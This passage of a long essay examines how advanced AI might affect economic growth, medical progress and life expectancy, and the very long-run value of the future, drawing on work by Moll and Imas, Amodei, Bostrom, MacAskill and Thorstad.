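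Faster research adds almost nothing to growth in any scenario. The model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so an economy that is 32 percent larger does at most a third more research. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger. This estimate is probably a lower bound, according to the paper. New ideas also never help AI to automate more tasks in this model, so any self-improvement by AI has to be included in the model's inputs. In the extreme scenario AI replaces people in 27 percent of their work and growth still doesn't explode, whereas in Davidson's model it explodes at 13 percent.

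The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out catastrophic risks, the effect of lost wages on demand, politics, business cycles and financial crises. The model also assumes that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. These simplifications mostly make the scenarios too optimistic. Other omissions make them too cautious, such as leaving out progress in robotics, which is the main reason the model stops at 2030.

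Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed with each other. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, some thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas think that AI's abilities are already exploding and that nothing in standard theory rules out double-digit growth. They still consider such growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it requires five assumptions to hold at once. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only 17 percent. But the assumptions aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also make it easier to automate everything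 else.

Very rapid growth requires automation that is fast and spreads through the whole economy. The obvious obstacle is physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* objects that people who predict explosive growth rarely explain in detail how better thinking would lead to better robots. They assume that robotics is limited more by a lack of intelligence than by a lack of real-world experiments. The best reply is that growth can become very fast long before machines do everything. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent with 30 percent of human work done with AI and no new robots. In the model that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. This reply is good for a short burst of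 growth but weaker for decades of it, because a burst from automating cognitive work ends when no cognitive work is left to automate.

Very rapid growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. If automated goods become very cheap, people may spend most of their money on things whose supply grows slowly, such as land, live performances or the company of other people. Measured growth would then slow, as in Trammell's example of food and music. If automated output grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, GDP grows by 24 percent when automated goods take 80 percent of spending, but by only 7 percent when they take 20 percent. One reply is that AI could invent new goods that people want to spend money on. A better one is that people could gain a great deal even as measured growth slows, and Moll and Imas agree that GDP may miss part of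 AI's benefits. That reply accepts their forecast about GDP but makes it less important for judging whether people are better off.

Full automation need not leave the economy short of customers, because everything an economy sells becomes somebody's income. If the owners of AI receive that income, they can spend it on themselves or on more data centres and robots, and governments can tax it and give it to people without work. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that full automation would destroy mass markets because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. His argument gives little reason to expect permanently slow growth, but it is a good reason to expect some bad years, and a severe recession is possible if millions of people lose their wages before owners or governments spend more.

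The case for very rapid growth assumes that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. Defenders can use AI too, and a fast-growing economy recovers quickly from a limited loss. If an attack destroyed 5 percent of output in an economy growing by 15 percent a year, growth would make up the loss in four to five months. To hold growth down for long, attacks would have to do that much damage several times a year or frighten firms out of using AI. Good regulation would make both less likely. This argument doesn't cover a catastrophe from which the economy never recovers.

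The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. Double-digit growth may not need this. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year while the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent. But this only partly removes the need for the assumption, because the scenario assumes that by 2030 AI will more than double productivity wherever people use it, and Anthropic says that would probably take self-improving AI.

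Together, the replies show that double-digit growth could happen for a year or two even if the five assumptions don't all fully hold, but they are much weaker evidence that it is likely by 2040.

### Fifteen years or a century

Ben Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't qualify, and only human beings count as people. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just fast enough for MacAskill's side to win.

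The odds imply a probability of 20 percent, but that isn't necessarily either side's estimate. People should expect to profit from taking the fast side if they think the chance is above 20 percent, and from taking the other side if they think it is lower. The fast side may need to be more confident than that, because its members would probably already be much richer if they won, so the winnings would matter less to them. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

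People who argue about "explosive growth" often mean different speeds, places and dates.

| Source | Growth per year | Where | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | Above 10% | Advanced economies | Next 10–15 years | Extremely unlikely |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | 15% per person, in one year | United States | End of 2033 | 20% implied by the odds |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About ten times the recent rate | World | End of the century | About even |

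*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the even odds and adds that Erdil and Besiroglu consider their estimate very uncertain. Those odds don't contradict Moll and Imas, who make no claim about 2080 or 2100. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones (2026) expects bottlenecks to slow AI's effects without cancelling them. If AI eventually removes nearly all of those bottlenecks, he thinks annual growth could exceed 5 percent, compared with the 2 percent per person that the United States has averaged for 150 years.

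Many mainstream forecasts of annual growth over the next decade are close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas call a reasonable baseline. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth: 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Added to normal growth of 2 percent, these give 3.5 and 4.8 percent.

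Growth at such rates would be enough for a very large gain by 2100 if it lasted, so a gain of that size doesn't depend on explosive growth. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year from 2026 is about 4 times as large in 2100, and one that grows by 4.5 percent is 26 times as large. Nobody in this debate has shown that 4.5 percent growth would last that long. Growth of 30 percent a year until 2100 would make the economy about 270 million times as large, so even people who expect explosive growth should expect it to end well before then.

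### Which premises matter most

The premise that investors can multiply AI labour is the most certain of the four, because they are already doing it. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. Reinvestment is less certain, but as long as machine workers are cheap, a fall in saving would slow growth without bringing back diminishing returns.

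Most of the disagreement about growth this century is about whether machines can do nearly all work, including physical work. In the simple growth model, an economy where AI does all cognitive work and no physical work eventually grows by 4.4 percent a year. If research then makes technology improve twice as fast, growth rises to almost 9 percent. If machines instead do 90 percent of all human work and technology improves no faster than today, growth reaches 17 percent. Bottlenecks make the tasks left to humans even more important.

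Over the next fifteen years, automated research probably matters most, because it could determine how soon robots can do physical work. AI systems doing research might solve the remaining problems of robotics within a few years if those problems are mainly about design and software. If robots instead have to learn from years of trial and error in homes and on building sites, automated research would help much less, and Moll and Imas would probably be right about the next fifteen years even if growth exploded later in the century.

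## Gains in health and length of life

If AI can do research by itself, it may speed up medicine as well as robotics. Medicine could make people much better off even when extra income can't. With γ = 2 in the welfare formula, unlimited consumption would raise an average American's welfare by only 17 percent. Additional healthy years don't lose value in this way, because someone who has had 80 good years can enjoy the 81st about as much as the 80th.

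Extra years come late in life, so their value depends on how much weight we give the future. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years, and medicine adds 20 healthy years at the end. Her remaining welfare rises by 50 percent if every year counts equally, and by 19 percent if she discounts the future at 3 percent a year. Even the smaller gain is slightly more than unlimited consumption could give her. Higher incomes also make extra years more valuable. With γ = 2, an American today should be willing to give up about six years' consumption for an extra year of life. Someone ten times richer should be willing to give up about 69 years' consumption, because little else she can buy would improve her life as much.

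### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument for very large health gains is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who used to work in biology and neuroscience. He predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it is developed. He uses "powerful AI" to mean something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people and can direct laboratory robots or human technicians.

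He thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. Examples include cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, and the rest of medical progress followed from them, ten years would yield about a century's worth.

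Amodei gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

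CRISPR is some evidence that a lack of insight can hold up a discovery for years, although part of the delay came from biologists first having to find out what CRISPR does. Experiments showed only in 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses. The repeated success of the same scientists is weaker evidence, because a scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money, better students and better equipment. CRISPR also shows how slowly treatments can follow a discovery. Researchers published the gene-editing method in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. If every discovery took eleven years to reach patients, a century's worth of discoveries made in the first ten years of powerful AI would reach them between years 11 and 21.

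Amodei accepts that biology is slowed by more than a lack of intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Clear data are scarce. Bodies are so complicated that it is hard to change one part without unpredictable effects on others. Clinical trials add years, partly because of bureaucracy he considers unnecessary. Because of these limits, he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He expects AI to get around some of them eventually, for example by finding tests on cells that predict what a drug will do in people.

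Amodei has since made bolder statements. At Davos in January 2025 he said that AI could double human lifespans in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Amodei then predicted cures for most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. His prediction was conditional on people managing to apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

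In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* notes that the timeline in his 2024 essay depended on powerful AI arriving, and that the essay set a different goal for each disease. For cancer, the goal was a 95 percent fall in deaths and new cases. For Alzheimer's, it was prevention, since existing damage may be very hard to reverse. The video forecast deserves more suspicion than the essay because it was aimed at people deciding whether to buy shares, while the essay attached many conditions to its predictions.

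Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a German politician and epidemiologist, called the timeline impossible. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that drug company executives made a narrower objection, that AI can't bypass development, trials and approval. This objection is harder to answer because it applies however capable the AI is.

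Medicine would also improve without AI. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A century at that pace would cut them by 87 percent, most of the way to his goal. AI's added benefit would be the lives saved by making that progress sooner. There would be many, since cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide.

### From an idea to a patient

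The drug rentosertib is a good test of how much time AI saves, because AI both identified its target in the body and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

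| Step | Rentosertib | How AI could shorten the step |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a drug | 18 months | Do most of the searching and design |
| Animal tests and first safety tests in people | 12 months | Run routine laboratory work, discard bad candidates early |
| Small trial to look for an effect | 71 patients, 12 weeks of treatment | Find suitable patients faster |
| Large trial | About 320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment | Find patients faster, supply drugs whose effects are easier to detect |
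| Approval | Expected in 2029 or 2030 | Prepare and check documents |

Insilico took 30 months to choose a target and design a drug, according to AJMC, a medical news site. Those steps commonly take three to six years, so AI probably saved a few years. But Insilico began its search in 2019, and the whole process will take ten or eleven years even if everything goes well. If AI had done all the early work overnight, patients would still have waited about eight years.

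Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading papers and forming hypotheses takes 5 percent of a research project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. He describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company got its speed largely by bringing chemical synthesis, cell tests and mouse tests into its own laboratory.

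In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*), and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's work. The survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

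Saving seven hours lets someone who works 45 hours a week do about 18 percent more, far less than ten times as much. But the survey measured tools that help scientists, while Amodei is predicting what happens when AI runs the research itself. Most use is still far from that. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

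Automated laboratories could relieve part of the bottleneck. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories that repeat experiments and measurements without people, although a human usually decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth running. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories mostly do certain kinds of chemistry, can be prohibitively expensive, and have much more difficulty with animals. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that mathematicians, by contrast, can both search for a result and decisively check it on a computer. AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about how quickly it will produce medicines.

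Human trials are the hardest part to shorten, but Amodei has a good argument that better drugs would shorten them. He says many trials are slow because they have to measure small benefits precisely. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial that needs 800 patients to detect a small benefit would need 32 if the drug worked five times as well. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks even that was too slow.

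However, a drug's strong effect doesn't make its rare side effects easier to find. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The vaccine trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching COVID. Researchers may have to give a drug that prevents Alzheimer's to healthy people many years before symptoms would appear, and they can't shorten that wait.

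Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose better candidates and three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments, although none would arrive sooner. A larger number of promising candidates would also need more volunteers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could search health records for suitable patients, which now takes a lot of manual work.

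Early results for the AI-designed drug rentosertib are encouraging, but they don't yet show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that, after 12 weeks in a small trial, the 18 patients given the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Eighteen patients is very few, and the trial was too short to measure whether they lived longer.

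### Curing diseases or slowing ageing

Curing a major disease adds surprisingly little to the average length of life. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky et al., 1990) estimates that eliminating all cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy. That average reflects a gain of about 15 years for each of the roughly one in five Americans who die of cancer, and no gain for everyone else. Eliminating cancer, diabetes and all diseases of the heart and circulation would add about 15 years to the average.

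These gains are small because an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. A person who survives cancer at 80 soon faces high risks of stroke, dementia and pneumonia. If medicine prevents a share *f* of the deaths at every age, everyone has the risk of a person who is younger by

8 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) years

and life expectancy rises by about that amount. Slowing ageing does something different, because it makes the risk itself take longer to double. The table compares the two in a simple model that starts with a life expectancy of 80.

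| Change, from birth | Life expectancy |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Prevent a fifth of deaths at every age | 83 |
| Prevent half of deaths at every age | 88 |
| Prevent 90 percent of deaths at every age | 107 |
| Risk of death doubles every 9 years | 88 |
| Risk of death doubles every 10 years | 97 |
| Risk of death doubles every 16 years | 144 |

Slowing ageing by a ninth adds about as much to life expectancy as preventing half of all deaths. Amodei suggests that life expectancy could reach 150. Cures alone would achieve that only if they prevented about 99.8 percent of deaths at every age, so reaching 150 would in practice require slowing ageing.

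People who are already old would gain much less than the table suggests. If a person starts treatment at 60 and her risk of death then doubles every 16 years instead of every 8, she would gain about 11 years rather than 64. She would need a treatment that repairs existing damage to gain much more.

Life expectancy also leaves out much of the value of cures, since many diseases do more harm through suffering than through early death. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most mental illness, including depression, addiction and schizophrenia. If a year with severe depression counts as 0.6 of a healthy year, curing someone who would have been ill for 20 years is worth eight healthy years, even if she lives no longer. Extra income is a poor substitute for such treatments, since it seems to do little for the least happy people once they are fairly well off.

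*The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to Americans, more than a year of US output. Adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion, nearly as much per year. The paper also finds that slowing ageing could be worth more than eradicating individual diseases, because it postpones many diseases at once.

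Most of that value would never appear in GDP. It is an estimate of what people would pay for longer and healthier lives, based largely on what they pay now to avoid small risks of dying. The figure for one year is therefore more reliable than the figure for ten, and neither shows whether anyone can slow ageing.

### Whether people could live much longer

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), Olshansky and his colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in ten places, including the countries where people live longest, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They doubt that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men in any of these populations will live to 100 this century, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

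Experts have predicted limits to life expectancy before and been wrong. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, passing one supposed maximum after another, which is a good reason to distrust any exact ceiling. But much of the early rise came from saving children, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent, so Olshansky's more recent figures are better evidence about what ordinary medical progress will do next.

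Optimists can also accept his figures and rely on his exception, a treatment that slows ageing. Nobody in his data had such a treatment, so the data can't be used to predict what would happen if AI found one. This reply is sound, but optimists still need a separate reason to expect such a treatment.

Amodei offers a historical reason and a biological one. Historically, average life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so he argues that doubling it again would continue the trend. This argument is weak because, as he acknowledges, the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. Saving an infant can add 75 years to a life, while saving an 80-year-old from one disease usually adds fewer than ten. His statement at Davos had the same weakness, because he assumed that science would double lifespans within a century even without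 AI.

His biological evidence is better. Some turtles live for 200 years, which shows that an animal's body can last that long. Drugs can also lengthen a mammal's life, since some already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. But treatments that work in rodents often fail in people, who already live far longer than rats.

Testing a treatment for ageing would be slow even if AI designed it quickly. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, so that the risk of death doubles every 16 years instead of every 8, and healthy 65-year-olds begin taking it. At first their risk is the same as that of untreated people their age, and the difference grows only gradually. In the model above, the drug would have prevented only about 11 percent of deaths after five years, and a trial would need more than 30,000 people to detect that reliably. Amodei therefore considers reliable biological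 markers of ageing the most important thing to find. A blood test that accurately predicted later death would let researchers compare treatments within months. They would first have to prove that improving the marker also lengthens life, since a drug might change the test result without slowing ageing.

A drug that adds a few healthy years seems quite possible within a decade or two of powerful AI, since researchers already have candidates to start from. A doubled lifespan within ten years is much less likely, and people couldn't observe it by then. At best, they would have a treatment and good reasons to expect it to work.

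### Who would get the treatments

New treatments often start very expensive. The first CRISPR treatment costs about $2.2 million per patient in the United States, because doctors have to remove, edit and return each patient's cells. A pill is usually cheap to manufacture, so its price can fall sharply when the patent expires. Governments of rich countries would have good reasons to pay for a pill that slowed ageing, since it would delay the illnesses that take up much of their health spending. Amodei also expects less strain on pension systems, because healthier old people could work more. That benefit would be smaller in an economy where AI does most of the work.

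Dario Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach poorer countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He cites the global campaign that eradicated smallpox and the possibility of a single-dose malaria vaccine. The history of HIV is less encouraging. Doctors in rich countries had effective drug combinations by 1996, but in 2003 only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them, while tens of millions were infected. Treatment expanded quickly once generic manufacturers cut prices and foreign donors paid for it, which suggests that the delay was due more to politics and money than to science.

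Better delivery of existing medicine could improve health as much as a cure for cancer. About 4.8 million children die before the age of five each year, mostly from causes that rich countries can prevent or treat. If existing medicine, food and clean water saved three-quarters of them, and each lived another 60 years, this would add about 216 million years of life each year. Curing cancer worldwide would save about ten million people a year, and if each lived another 15 years, this would add about 150 million years of life.

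Most of these children could be saved without any new scientific discovery, so AI would get credit only to the extent that it got existing care to them. It could do so by planning vaccination campaigns, giving medical advice where there are no doctors, or making rich countries so wealthy that the cost seemed trivial, though those countries could already afford most of it. Amodei is less confident that AI can overcome poverty and corruption than that it can invent new technology. Cheap AI advice would partly make up for a shortage of nurses or clinics, but even a much richer world might leave these children without medicine if governments chose to spend the money on something else.

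## Gains in the very long run

Higher incomes and better medicine would benefit people who are alive now or will be born soon. But humanity could survive on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and if it settled other planets, vastly more people could live in the future than have ever lived. For anyone who gives moral weight to these future people, AI's most important effects are on the chance that they will exist and on how good their lives will be.

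Money can improve one person's life only so much, but that doesn't limit total welfare, because twice as many people with equally good lives have twice the welfare.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support ten billion people. If those 10²³ people each live for a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. The number is much larger if computers can run conscious minds. Bostrom estimated that future technology could get 10⁴² operations per second from each star and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once, and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ possible lives.

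Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, so this is not an argument for building advanced AI as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last a billion years, raising the probability that it does by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that time, which would justify a delay of ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

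The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that they count as much as present ones, and that their value adds up without limit. It fails if we discount future welfare at a constant rate. At 1 percent a year, a constant level of welfare that lasts forever is worth only about as much as a hundred years of the same welfare without discounting.

### Who counts when AI is delayed

Suppose governments delay advanced AI by ten years, and the extra safety work reduces the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose also that AI would give everyone alive when it arrives 20 more years of life. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 620 million would die during the delay and miss those years. The eight billion people now alive would otherwise have about 60 years left on average, including the extra 20. Assume that if humanity survives, ten billion people will live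 on Earth at any time for the next million years.

| Effect of the delay | People alive now | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Some people die before the new medicine arrives | −12.4 billion years of life | – |
| The risk of extinction falls by one percentage point | +4.8 billion years of life | +100 trillion years of life |

The delay is a mistake on a person-affecting view, because people now alive lose a net 7.6 billion years of life, but it is well worth it on an impersonal view, because future people gain about 13,000 times that amount. This example requires only a long future on Earth, not space travel.

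A person-affecting view leaves out people born in 2150, even though many people will be alive then whatever we do, because no particular one of them would be better or worse off if AI were delayed. A ten-year delay would change whom people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations almost entirely different individuals would exist.

That reasoning is also the view's main weakness. It implies that a policy that left everyone in 2150 poor and ill would have harmed none of them if it also changed who was born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody, and thought the second many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people (recounted in Thorstad 2023, *High risk, low reward*). But the impersonal view also has an awkward implication. It implies that a couple who decide against having a happy child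 have made the world worse, other things equal, which many people who care about humanity's survival don't believe.

A person-affecting view doesn't always favour speed. Bostrom argues that if nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, which makes it a disaster comparable with world poverty or disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, they have much more to lose from extinction, but they also have to avoid dying of old age first. He returns to that trade-off in his 2026 paper on timing.

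### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks most of what is at stake remains even after humanity is safe, whereas Bostrom's argument can suggest that regulation has then achieved its purpose. MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe above 80 percent, but he expects the future, if we do survive, to be less than 10 percent as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

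If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exactly 80 percent, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve exactly 10 percent of the value of the best future, then the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 percent. Making sure that a surviving civilisation reached the best future would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. But MacAskill considers the two kinds of work about equally important, because improving the distant future may be much harder.

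Here, a future is "10 percent of the best" if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse to swap a pleasant future for that gamble values that future at more than 10 percent.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They argue that a rich and peaceful civilisation could make a serious moral mistake without noticing, as many past societies did with slavery. It might keep its population small when a large one would be far better. It might be wrong about what makes a life good, and create minds that feel constant bliss but have no knowledge or friendships. It might let whoever arrives first claim whole galaxies.

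If the value of a future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, one mistake could be enough to lose most of that value. With four factors at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.1, the average is 0.74 but the product is 0.07. If five factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

This model largely assumes its conclusion. It multiplies its factors together, so each extra factor halves the expected value, and adding them up would give a very different result. Multiplying makes sense in some cases, since severe depression can ruin a life in which everything else is going well, but a great library with no music section is still a great library. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures of negative value, which are easy to imagine.

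A future can fall far short of the best and still be much better than a world without AI. Moorhouse similarly says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be wildly better than today's world. MacAskill's low percentages are therefore weak evidence against the claim that well-regulated AI would make the world better off. They mainly suggest that the gain could be much larger than survival alone would bring.

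They also imply that a rule can prevent extinction and still do harm. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a hypothetical world government that eliminates a 1 percent risk of extinction from engineered diseases but permanently makes civilisation 5 percent worse by increasing authoritarian control. If the future without this government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, creating it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replies that most changes this lasting would destroy over 90 percent of the future's value and so count as catastrophes. If so, people who concentrate on preventing catastrophe would already be trying to prevent most of these changes.

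### Whether value levels off

Much of the disagreement is about whether a civilisation with twice the resources can be twice as good. On the linear view it can, because value grows in proportion to resources. Our descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a paradise that filled only the Milky Way would be worth about one 20-billionth of the best future. The alternative view is that value levels off, so a civilisation can get close to the maximum with a small part of those resources.

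Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have ended war and restored nature, and very little suffering remains. On a linear view of value, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of this utopia. Hardly anyone would agree, which is a good reason to think that a rich, free and safe civilisation would already have most of what matters.

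Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this judgment is surprisingly hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose the total value of the universe has a maximum. The universe probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can move the total only a tiny way along the curve towards that maximum, and a tiny piece of a curve is almost straight. In practice, this view is then almost the same as the linear view.

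Suppose instead that the maximum applies only to the value humanity adds. If happiness and suffering each level off separately, a very small share of suffering can greatly reduce the value of an enormous civilisation. If a civilisation spans 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of it is suffering, that is a whole star system of misery, which could cancel more than half of the greatest possible good. If we subtract suffering from happiness before applying the maximum, a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

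These are problems for the theories, but they are a weak reason to accept the gamble. Most people can be much more confident that a 99.999 percent chance of extinction is too great a risk than that any particular formula for value is correct. Someone unsure which theory is right could also average them. In an example from *No Easy Eutopia*, the common-sense utopia is worth 80 percent of the best future under each of two theories that cap value, and almost nothing under a linear theory, so the average is 53 percent. But that average depends on how the theories are put on a common scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most reasonable scales give the linear theory more weight.

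People with different values may not have to settle the question. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want to fill the universe with happy minds, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Partly because of such bargains, MacAskill now expects a surviving civilisation to achieve 5 to 10 percent of the value of the best future, up from less than 1 percent, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Bargains are less likely to help if a few people hold all the power. They could also go badly wrong if one group extorted another by threatening to create things the other finds terrible, such as vast numbers of suffering animals.

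### How long the future is likely to be

Bostrom's numbers require a very long future, and David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high shouldn't expect one. Let each century of human life be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. If we could remove this century's risk but not change later ones, the gain would be exactly *v*, the value of a single century, whatever *r* is. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel.

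The result is less striking if later centuries are better than earlier ones, but high risk still shortens the future. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the value of a century grows with the square of its number. The reduction is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent per century, and about five million times as much when it is 0.02 percent.

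People who think the danger is high and the stakes astronomical must therefore assume that the danger will fall sharply. If the risk is 20 percent this century and one in 10,000 per century afterwards, removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20 percent. According to a summary by Harris, Thorstad rejects three reasons to expect such a fall: that people will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that settling other planets will protect us. Settling other planets would do little to protect us from misaligned AI, for example. Readers of the summary objected that he discusses advanced AI only in a footnote, although it may be the main reason people expect the danger to fall.

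Well-regulated AI might reduce other risks, for instance by detecting new diseases early. But it would have to keep the world safe for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, existential risk must be less than about two in a million per century.

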